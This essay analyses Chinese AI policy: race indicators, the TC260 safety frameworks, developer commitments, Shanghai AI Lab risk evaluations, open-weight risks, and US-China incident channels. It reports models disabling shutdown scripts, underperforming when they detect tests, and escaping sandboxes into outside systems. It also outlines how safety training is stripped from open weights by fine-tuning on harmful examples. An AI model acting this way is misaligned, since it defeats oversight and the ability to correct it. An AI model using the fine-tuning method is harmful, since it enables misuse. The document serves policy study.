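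The point about certification is good, though a frightened government might skip the tests. The nuclear comparison is weaker because it assumes that AI keeps progressing at about today's speed, whereas in AI 2027 a few months can bring years' worth of progress. Graylin also thinks the frontier gap is two or three months, which is shorter than government testers have found.

He suggests that the contest is like a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. On this view, America is chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself, while China collects hares such as AI for factories and hospitals. But in AI 2027 one company builds superintelligence without help, so the comparison assumes an answer to the main question, which is whether that is possible. Ó hÉigeartaigh is more cautious. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues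 quote, he accepts that AI may at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

### Telling a race from a rollout

A country that mainly wants to use AI widely would spread its chips around and encourage many cheap models, while one racing for superintelligence would concentrate its chips on research, buy good chips wherever it could, and keep its best models to itself.

| Sign of a race for superintelligence | China in late 2026 |
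|---|---|
| One project controls most of the compute | No; the largest cluster in the plans above would have about 4% |
| Developers pool their work and keep it secret | No; they compete, and many publish their weights |
| The state sets a date and a budget for AGI | No; the five-year plan only promises to explore paths |
| The country buys every good chip it can | No; Beijing has held back H200s |
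| The state takes control of developers | Partly; it has about 5% of DeepSeek and vets American investors |
| The state restricts researchers' movements | Yes, for some, as of 2025 |
| Developers aim for AGI | Yes, several |

The missing signs are those that would require a government to give up a lot, such as taking chips away from companies that are using them. Holding passports and buying small stakes takes little by comparison, and a government might do both just to protect trade secrets. China in late 2026 therefore looks like a country that is deploying AI widely and has several private companies trying to build AGI, with the state as an increasingly important investor. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls the Chinese approach "managed pluralism", which fits this evidence better than a single project does.

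AI 2027 was wrong about at least the date of the merger. A merger could still happen later, since the state's share of DeepSeek's fundraising rose from 2% to 27% in a few months, and Graylin accepts that Beijing can direct these companies when it thinks critical interests are at stake. DeepSeek's plans for 2027 may test this. If it lists on the stock market, it will have to publish accounts, which would make it much harder for the state to move the company's chips and researchers into a national project unnoticed.

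## Does the Chinese state take the danger of AI seriously?

China's leaders have left AI development to competing companies, so it matters a lot whether they see any danger in what those companies are building. They say they do, and their warnings have become increasingly specific since 2024. Official documents now describe AI that copies itself, hides its abilities from testers and competes with humans for control. But the rules that bind Chinese companies mostly cover what AI products may show or tell the public, and none of the main ones would stop a company from training a dangerous model.

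### What "safety" means in Chinese documents

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In documents about AI it can refer to any of these:

- Control of content and public order: a model is unsafe if it produces political statements or other material that the authorities forbid.
- Misuse: somebody uses AI for fraud, hacking or making weapons.
- Loss of control: the AI does things that nobody told it to do, and people may be unable to stop it.

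Takeover scenarios are about loss of control, but the technology analyst Paul Triolo writes in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that *anquan*, the Chinese word for both "safety" and "security", has more often meant public safety and social stability.

The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*, is also ambiguous. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reports that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of it. In ordinary use, it can mean that a machine stops following its rules or that people can no longer manage the machine, so a faulty delivery robot might qualify. Officials also apply the term to human misuse. A government-backed framework, quoted in a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025), refers to "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" for nuclear, biological, chemical and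 missile weapons, a danger that comes mainly from people who learn to build them. Counting how often the term appears would therefore exaggerate how much Chinese officials worry about AI takeover.

### General principles, 2023 to 2026

Most of the high-level texts are short on detail, and few of them bind anyone outside the government.

- October 2023: Xi Jinping proposes the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles addressed to other governments. It asks that AI always remain under human control. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, highlights its call for AI that is safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. The initiative has no legal force.
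- November 2023: China signs the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, as does the United States. The signatories accept that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether or not anyone intends it. The declaration is not a treaty.
- July 2024: The Party's Central Committee holds its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years. Its decision calls for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" but doesn't define safety. The decision instructs officials, not companies. Singer and Sheehan note that months then passed without clear signs of a safety institute connected to the government.
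- January 2025: Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang tells the World Economic Forum in Davos that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. This is a speech to foreign politicians and executives.
- April 2025: Xi tells a Politburo study session that AI could bring unprecedented risks. Such sessions signal priorities to officials but create no legal duties.
- July 2025: Premier Li Qiang speaks at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where the organisers release a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the text, which calls AI an "international public good". The plan consists of proposals to other countries.
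- October 2025: China's legislature amends the Cybersecurity Law, with effect from January 2026. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring. The law is binding, but this article gives duties to the state, not to developers.
- March 2026: The new five-year plan sets goals for officials up to 2030. The Party's recommendations for the plan ask for better AI laws, rules on use and ethical guidelines, all in general terms.

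Early in this period, the people who spelled out the danger of losing control of AI were mainly senior academics and experts close to the government. Singer and Sheehan say that before then, "AI safety" in China had largely meant controlling content.

### The safety frameworks

The detailed warnings come from a standards body, National Technical Committee 260 (TC260). Every September since 2024, it has published an AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

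SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) says the committee wrote the first version to put Xi's 2023 initiative into effect. That version already included a brief AI takeover scenario. The committee could not rule out that future AI might acquire outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report.

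Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, added a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence to the scenario. It also introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary on the regulator's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) reports that this version also introduced principles for grading risks.

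Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, and much of its evidence is about existing models. In the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee writes that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement. It wonders whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control. Among the risks inherent in models, it lists taking permissions and resources without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, hiding true abilities and refusing instructions. It also describes three kinds of incident reported by the industry:

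- Some models kept working after users ordered them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done.
- Some broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

The last item closely resembles the July 2026 intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The committee concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt AI and to trust safety tests. In AI 2027, the Americans suspect DeepCent-2 of passing their tests in this way.

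Another September report, linked to China's internet regulator, goes further on the risks of advanced AI. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, wrote about it in the newspaper *Al Bayan*. The report lists dangers ranging from attacks on power, transport and health systems to a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence. It recommends evaluation before release and monitoring afterwards.

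The frameworks are guidance. In an interview, Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, calls version 3.0 a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies (华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026), so companies have some reason to follow it, though it's hard to know how much. The committee calls promoting AI innovation and development the first priority, and on catastrophic risks it promises only to study rules that everyone might accept.

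### Xi's speech in July 2026

Xi addressed the danger of AI in person at the 2026 World AI Conference. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He also asks for precise and effective oversight, and for constant work on measures to "forestall loss of control".

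The phrase about human control dates from 2023, so it shows little by itself. The mention of loss of control is newer. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls it Xi's first known reference to losing control of AI specifically. His warning at a Politburo study session in January was about future technologies in general.

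Arcesati isn't sure that Xi meant what Western researchers mean by misaligned AI. An essay in the Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, seemed to define human control more broadly, to include preserving human judgement and power. The one hint she found that he did mean misalignment was his phrase "inherent and secondary risks", which might mean that he was worried about flaws in the models themselves.

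The September framework makes her hint a little stronger. It uses the same categories, and it puts models that deceive their evaluators among the inherent risks and AI that escapes human control among the secondary ones. Xi's speechwriters were probably borrowing the committee's vocabulary, in which case the technical warnings had reached at least the people around him. (The committee also counts foreign export controls as an inherent risk, so the category is a very broad one.)

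A speech by Xi doesn't create legal duties, but officials look to it for direction. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected this one to lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. Ministries started drafting such rules in the autumn.

### Rules that companies must obey

China has regulated generative AI more heavily than most countries. Its 2023 rules require all public-facing generative AI products to uphold core socialist values, and companies must register their algorithms for review before release. Sacks says the review is mainly meant to check whether models obey Chinese censorship. According to Singer and Sheehan, specialised teams from the internet regulator audit how often models respond acceptably to politically sensitive questions. The regulator registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023.

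The labelling rules, in force since September 2025, address deception by requiring services to put a visible notice on AI-generated content and embed a hidden tag in the file. The July 2026 rules on human-like services protect users of companion chatbots, some of whom might harm or kill themselves after talking to one. Sacks met many companies that were nervous about complying, and some withdrew their AI agents from app stores.

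Newer measures address dangers closer to those in takeover scenarios. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines for AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own. The three agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from bad behaviour. Users are supposed to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. According to The Standard's version of the Reuters report, China is also drafting a compulsory national standard for agent safety, perhaps the first in the world.

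| Measure | Status in November 2026 | Main concern | Would it reach a model used only inside a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules | Binding since 2023 | Political content | No |
| Labelling rules | Binding since September 2025 | Deceptive content | No |
| Rules on human-like services | Binding since July 2026 | Harm to users | No |
| Guidelines for agents | Issued in May 2026 | Agents that misbehave | Unclear |
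| National standard for agents | In drafting | Agents that misbehave | Not settled |
| Export ban on dangerous AI tools | Draft | Cyberattacks | Only if the company exports it |
| Rules for the whole AI life cycle | Planned | Safety from development to use | Possibly |

The last column matters because the disaster in AI 2027 begins with models that OpenBrain uses for its own research. A Chinese company in the same position would have no public product to register.

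The life-cycle rules could close this gap. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission said the commission was speeding up legislation to supervise AI from development through to use, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*. Developers would have to disclose risks, incidents and security flaws. But he promised transition periods and trial schemes to ease the burden on companies. Nobody has yet published the thresholds or penalties, so it is unclear how strict the rules will be.

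China would also need an organization able to do the testing. Triolo thinks the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that builds its own models, has much of the necessary skill. But he sees little public evidence that it can demand access to another developer's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' decisions.

### Reasons to doubt the official language

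Alvin Wang Graylin attended the same conference as Triolo and left with nearly the opposite impression. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. They paid little attention to biological or chemical weapons. He thinks proposals about loss of control are unlikely to get far in Beijing, and that ones about criminals and terrorists have a better chance.

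The language is also useful abroad. The regulator published all three frameworks in English and Chinese. In its statement on version 2.0, it said the document would help advance cooperation on AI safety through multilateral bodies, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group points out that Beijing treated the safety of foundation models as a distant problem while its own models lagged. Now that those models are near the frontier and China wants to lead on global rules, its leaders have more reason to show that they share other countries' fears.

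There are also signs of a campaign against export controls. Right after his remarks on human control, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a common Chinese complaint about American restrictions. Version 3.0 accuses certain countries of using export controls to cut off the supply of chips, software and tools. Several people in Chinese AI told Graylin that if Washington cared about safety, it would let them have more computing power, because short-staffed and under-equipped labs cut corners.

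China's reaction to American warnings in September 2026 looks especially self-interested. After Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other American executives called for slower development, *China Daily* described their proposal as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's version of the Reuters report. The *Global Times* argued that shutting China out would make loss of control more likely. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry's spokesman, criticised "fearmongering" on the day that TC260 published its most alarming framework so far. The next day he called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

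Domestic control is another motive. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, fears enemies who use AI rather than AI that acts on its own. In September he warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure. According to Sacks, he also described AI-driven "cognitive warfare" as a direct threat to the country's political and ideological security.

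### Reasons to think the concern is real

The order of events suggests that the language is not mainly diplomatic. A technical framework first gave the detailed account of AI seeking power in 2024, nearly two years before Xi spoke of AI-specific loss of control. A propaganda line would more likely have started with him. Complaining about export controls also didn't require a standards committee to discuss disabled shutdown scripts or models that fake poor results.

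Other officials have been specific as well. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong of the internet regulator called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape sandboxes (closed test environments) and attack real systems. Wang spoke six weeks after the conference where Graylin found the regulators focused on content, so Graylin's report may be out of date. It also relies on private conversations, so he and Triolo may instead have talked to different people. Triolo spent much of his time with the institutes that study advanced AI, and a leading safety researcher told him that Xi's safety comments "could have been written by me".

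The draft export ban is perhaps the best evidence, because a strict ban would put at risk some of the users and goodwill that open-weight models have won China around the world. The Commerce Ministry proposed in October to stop the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Models that it considers world-leading might also face limits abroad, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. But Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, thinks Beijing wants tighter export controls because it sees these capabilities as strategic assets. The ban could reflect either that motive or concern about the danger, and it would leave the same models available inside China.

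The Party's desire for control makes Xi's interest in keeping AI under human control fairly believable. A government that won't tolerate an independent newspaper would presumably dislike an AI that ignores orders, whatever it thinks about human extinction. But the same desire may lead inspectors to look for the wrong problems, since a misaligned model could give the approved answer to every political question.

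The evidence that the Chinese state is willing to slow AI development is much weaker. Reuters reports that Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as powerful but governable through standards, regulation and state oversight. Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". Nothing in the public record suggests that Xi is as frightened as the General Secretary in AI 2027, and Chinese state media rejected the kind of slowdown that the scenario's China supports.

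### What Washington did in the same years

American policy has been less consistent. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The following month the United States declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, which China signed.

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes an order on advanced AI that Trump issued in June 2026. Under the order, agencies design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The order focuses on cybersecurity and rejects compulsory licensing.

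An American developer can refuse a test for dangerous abilities, while a Chinese developer must submit to a review mainly about content. China's system would be easier to extend, because companies already have to register and regulators already know how to block a release. The United States has the more relevant tests, and CAISI has published results for Chinese models as well.

The two countries also differ in who raises the alarm. In the United States, many of the loudest warnings in 2026 came from people inside the leading companies, while the White House was reluctant to impose rules. Graylin found that Chinese developers generally treated safety as a matter of obeying the government and mostly did not make loss of control a priority. Neither country yet has a national rule requiring developers to show that they can control a model before using it for their own research.

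## Do Chinese developers guard against dangerous AI?

In AI 2027, DeepCent has less alignment expertise than OpenBrain had, and it settles for a quick fix that fails. Real Chinese developers have promised to test their models, and some Chinese laboratories now look for deception and hidden goals. But most of the published work on those dangers comes from research institutes, not from the companies that build the leading models.

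### What the companies promised

In December 2024, 17 companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The signatories include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance's cloud business, but Moonshot and Xiaomi are missing from the first list. The companies made six promises:

- to put someone in charge of AI safety and set up a specialised team
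- to have red teams, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, test it before each release or update
- to protect training data and users' data
- to look for security holes in their infrastructure and prepare for incidents
- to tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and risks
- to study new dangers, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots

Under these promises, the companies give priority to testing large models' reasoning and decision-making, and their performance in fields such as education, healthcare and law. A model could do well on all of these tests and still help someone make a pathogen. The companies also agree to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but don't say what those might be or what happens when a model crosses one.

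Companies had made firmer promises on this point at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they assess risks and when they might decide not to deploy a model. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025).

In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) infers from some identical wording that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. He suggests that the Chinese version puts less weight on red lines because Beijing wanted to look welcoming to AI after its crackdown on technology companies. A reason he gives for taking the Chinese promises seriously is that the alliance works under the guidance of the industry ministry, and its working groups' recommendations in 2019 and 2020 became the foundation for binding rules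 on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) report in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by October 2025. They describe compliance elsewhere as patchy and note that DeepSeek did not join a second round of Chinese commitments in July 2025. A reader objected that the second round was only a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first round. That may be a fair defence of DeepSeek, though it relies on the companies' own accounts. It does not answer the criticism of Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI over their Seoul commitments.

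### Red lines, yellow lines and 18 models

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, published more definite thresholds in July 2025. In their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a red line is an intolerable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model could contribute to one. They set these lines by considering where people will use the model, who or what might cause harm (possibly the model itself), and which abilities the harm would require.

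The answers place each model in a green, yellow or red zone. Developers may release a green model as usual and monitor it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is red, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is low enough, so DeepCent would have had to stop if it had followed this rule.

The laboratory then applied the framework to 18 models: nine American, eight Chinese and one French. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) reported that none had crossed a red line.

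| Danger | What the laboratory looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Breaking into practice servers and writing working exploits | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to share the developers' goal while pursuing another | All green |
| Self-replication | Copying itself, with everything it needs to run, to another machine | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception | Lying under pressure, or doing badly in tests on purpose | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
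| Persuasion | Shifting the opinions of people or other models | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Hazardous knowledge, refusals, and fixing faulty laboratory procedures | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Collusion | Several agents working together on fraud | Not assigned a zone |

These dangers matter in takeover stories, and the methods resemble those used abroad. The laboratory ran some of the tests using software from Britain's AI Security Institute. It also reported that newer models were gradually scoring worse on safety in cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

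The overall result is less reassuring than it sounds. The laboratory chose both the thresholds and the models, and it did not include any of its own InternLM models. Several of the American models were smaller or cheaper versions, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, so the study did not compare the two countries' best models. By July 2026, Kimi K3 could sometimes complete a whole simulated attack on a company network, so the study's green result for cyberattacks, from a year earlier, is weak evidence about current Chinese models.

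The green result for hidden goals is hard to interpret whenever the test was run, because a model may pass either by having no hidden goal or by hiding one well. Testing for deliberate underperformance helps, but a sufficiently capable model might conceal that too.

The laboratory's update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added harder hacking scenarios and measured how well newly released models persuade one another. It also examined how agents go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools, and tested countermeasures. Its five subjects exclude biological and chemical weapons, although these were one of the least settled areas in the first study.

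### Why open weights change the problem

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for abuse and ban users. Someone who downloads the weights escapes all of that. The model's safety training is the only one of these protections that stays with the file, and it is easy to remove. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe how this can happen:

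1. Someone trains the model further on a small number of harmful examples. The original model can write the examples itself if the attacker prompts it well.
2. The altered model stops refusing dangerous requests.
3. The attacker posts it online, and people with no skill in training models can use it.

Users can also weaken the safety training by accident when they train the model on ordinary data for a harmless purpose. The developer can't see any of this or recall the file. But running and retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power, so for those the danger comes mainly from well-funded groups.

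Concordia AI wrote this framework with Zhipu (Z.ai), so it gives some idea of how a leading Chinese developer thinks about the problem. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers attack their models before release as a well-equipped criminal would, and judge the models by what they can do without safeguards. An open model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

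They consider removing hazardous material before training the most promising defence, because the model then never learns it. Models trained this way resist harmful retraining much better than models that developers patch afterwards, and they do no worse on unrelated tasks. A user can still supply the missing knowledge through documents or a search tool. Making a finished model forget hazardous material works less well. Researchers have broken some of the best methods for doing so by retraining the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

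Tse and colleagues also suggest releasing riskier models in stages, and cite Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as an example. Because the model could be used in attacks, Zhipu first let selected security partners test it in controlled settings. It then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is the company's own account, but a delay puts a developer at a disadvantage when its competitors are releasing models every few months. American companies have also limited early access to models that are good at hacking. They can keep those limits for as long as they like, but Zhipu's ended when it published the weights.

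A weaker part of the framework is its advice to do less testing when a model is well behind the best closed ones, on the grounds that an open model adds little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. This rule is convenient for Chinese developers, who are usually months behind. But an open model with its safeguards removed will help a criminal where an equally capable closed American model might refuse. The open model should therefore be compared with what a criminal can actually get a closed model to do.

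Open weights also make some kinds of safety work easier. Outside researchers can study a model's internal workings and check the developer's claims, which they mostly can't do through a chat window. Cybersecurity defenders can also run the model on their own machines. According to Kristy Loke in Graylin and colleagues, defenders used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 during the cyberattack on Hugging Face in July 2026, after a closed American model refused to help.

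It is less clear whether openness helps or hurts with the danger in AI 2027. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This is partly reasonable, since a model with bad goals has them whether or not anyone can download it. But if many copies are running on strangers' computers, the developer can't switch them all off. Outside researchers can also inspect a model only after its release. In the scenario, DeepCent keeps its best AI inside a guarded site, where they couldn't look for hidden goals.

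### How American developers compare

American developers have published much more than Chinese developers about when they would hold back a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated review, lists twelve companies, none of them Chinese, with policies that set thresholds for dangerous abilities. Nine are American companies or their subsidiaries, and the other three are in Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

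A published policy shows that a company has thought about where it might stop and gives outsiders something to hold it to, but it doesn't show that the company will stop. Chinese companies may have internal rules that they don't publish, though the developers Graylin met in Shanghai mostly treated safety as a matter of obeying the government.

The AI agents known to have entered outside systems without permission in 2026 came from American companies. But those companies also disclose more than Chinese ones, so the lack of Chinese reports doesn't show that Chinese agents behave better.

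Some criticism of Chinese models rests on very little evidence. Singer mentions that an early DeepSeek model was easy to trick and reportedly gave a user a recipe for methamphetamine. One successful trick shows that the safeguards could fail, but testers would have to try the same tricks on an American developer's models and compare the success rates to know whether DeepSeek's safeguards were weaker.

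### Who would notice a bad fix?

In AI 2027's slowdown ending, OpenBrain avoids DeepCent's mistake by going back to a model that reasons in readable English. Its researchers train the model in several ways, read its reasoning each time to see which of the intended goals it has adopted, and use what they learn to train a better successor. Hundreds of alignment researchers join the project to do this. To do the same, DeepCent would need similar researchers, a model whose reasoning they could read, and permission to take the time.

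China would not be starting from nothing if it had to align an AGI, because some of its researchers already work on AI safety. Concordia AI had counted more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations by the end of 2024, according to *AI Safety in China*. Shanghai AI Laboratory now also studies interpretability. In Beijing, Zeng Yi's institute works on catastrophic and existential risks, including those from AI agents that act on their own. The institute's benchmark for such risks, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), has 21 authors. That is about twice as many people as the alignment team on the fictional OpenBrain's secret project had before outsiders joined, though writing a benchmark is not the same as aligning an AGI.

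These researchers mostly work outside the companies that would need them. The benchmark paper lists affiliations only with research institutes, laboratories and a university, none of them a leading model developer. Elmgren and colleagues judged in October 2025 that China's safety research was still far less mature than America's. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which connects many of the institutes, had no dedicated staff or budget. American policy may also have slowed the exchange of ideas. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the institutes in the network, on the Entity List. The listing doesn't forbid non-commercial contact, but it probably discourages it.

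AI 2027 is therefore probably right that a Chinese developer would have less alignment expertise at hand. A national project could partly fix this by bringing the institutes' researchers into the guarded site, as OpenBrain does with outside researchers, but someone would still have to listen to them. In the story, the Party orders DeepCent to use the quick fix, and a company that sees safety mainly as compliance would find it hard to refuse.

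More expertise might not be enough either. In the race ending, OpenBrain's own safety researchers warn that Agent-4 may be misaligned. The company adjusts its written rules for the model, retrains it a little, and carries on once the warning signs disappear.

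## Would China negotiate limits on AI?

An agreement to slow down would give developers in both countries more time to notice that a fix for a misaligned AI had failed. In AI 2027, China asks for such an agreement several times. The real Chinese government has held talks with Washington about AI since 2024, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to warn each other about serious incidents. But nothing they have agreed to so far limits which AI systems either country may train.

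### Why the side that is behind may want a freeze

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the race as its supporters see it. Two countries each decide whether to race, and the numbers rank the results for each of them, with 4 the best:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| A races | A 4, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing in either case, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held back.

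Fear of the AI itself changes the calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that if either country races, the danger lowers both countries' payoffs by d points. A country that races alone then gets 4 − d. If d is more than 1, that is less than the 3 it gets when both hold back, so it would rather hold back as long as the other does too. But if the other country is already racing, it gets 2 − d by racing and −d by holding back, so it races however large d is, unless a second racer adds a lot of extra danger. Two frightened governments would therefore want a deal, but each would need to be confident that the other was keeping it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that neither should assume the other is certain to race, because each can influence what the other does.

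In the table, the two countries are equals. A country that is behind has another reason to want a freeze if it expects to fall further behind, since a freeze would stop the gap from growing. But if it expects to catch up, it has a reason to oppose a freeze, which would keep it in second place.

A Chinese offer could therefore come from fear of losing, fear of AI, or both. These motives predict different behaviour if the gap closes:

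- If China mainly fears losing, it will lose interest in limits as it draws level. Until then it will want chips at least as much as it wants rules.
- If China mainly fears AI, its interest will last or grow, because its own companies will have dangerous models too. It should also be willing to accept inspections, and to restrain its companies without waiting for Washington.
- If it fears both, it will probably keep asking for rules on accidents and terrorists but lose interest in a general freeze.

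Official Chinese warnings about loss of control became more specific while Chinese models were improving. This could reflect fear of AI, a wish to lead on global rules, or both.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to lead AI governance. The two sides issued no joint statement.

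That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting but set up no way to check it. The promise was probably easy to make, but it still had some substance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. China's nuclear arsenal is much smaller than that of the United States.

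### The incident channel

Trump's meeting with Xi in South Korea in October 2025 was mostly about trade. His administration held its first AI dialogue with China in September 2026, also as part of trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) noted that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

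Xi visited the White House a few days later. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis*. Each government then published its own text. The two texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. Both announce a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but the White House calls the dialogue the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, while Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

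The "super intelligence" in the American name is Trump's preferred term for all AI, so the name doesn't imply that the two governments are discussing AI far beyond human ability. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording" and neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi liked the term, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

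The channel will need a lot of work before anyone can use it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Each government would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. China's planned life-cycle rules would require developers to disclose incidents, while Trump's June 2026 order relies on voluntary cooperation.

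Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates deliberate attacks from accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research. The trouble in AI 2027 starts with unexpected behaviour during research, which is probably the hardest to report. A government that warned its rival about a model deceiving its developers would also reveal that the model existed and roughly how capable it was.

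Economic officials are running the dialogue. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, led the September round, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News. When a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry in October when the dialogue would meet, the spokeswoman told him to ask the department in charge (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). Having economic officials in charge makes it easier to exchange safety measures for concessions on chips or tariffs, but it also means that a trade dispute could end the talks.

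The next exchange was due in November, and United Daily News gives 27 November as the confirmed date. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he had earlier suggested discussing uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other groups. A useful result would be an agreed list of incidents that each side must report.

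### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

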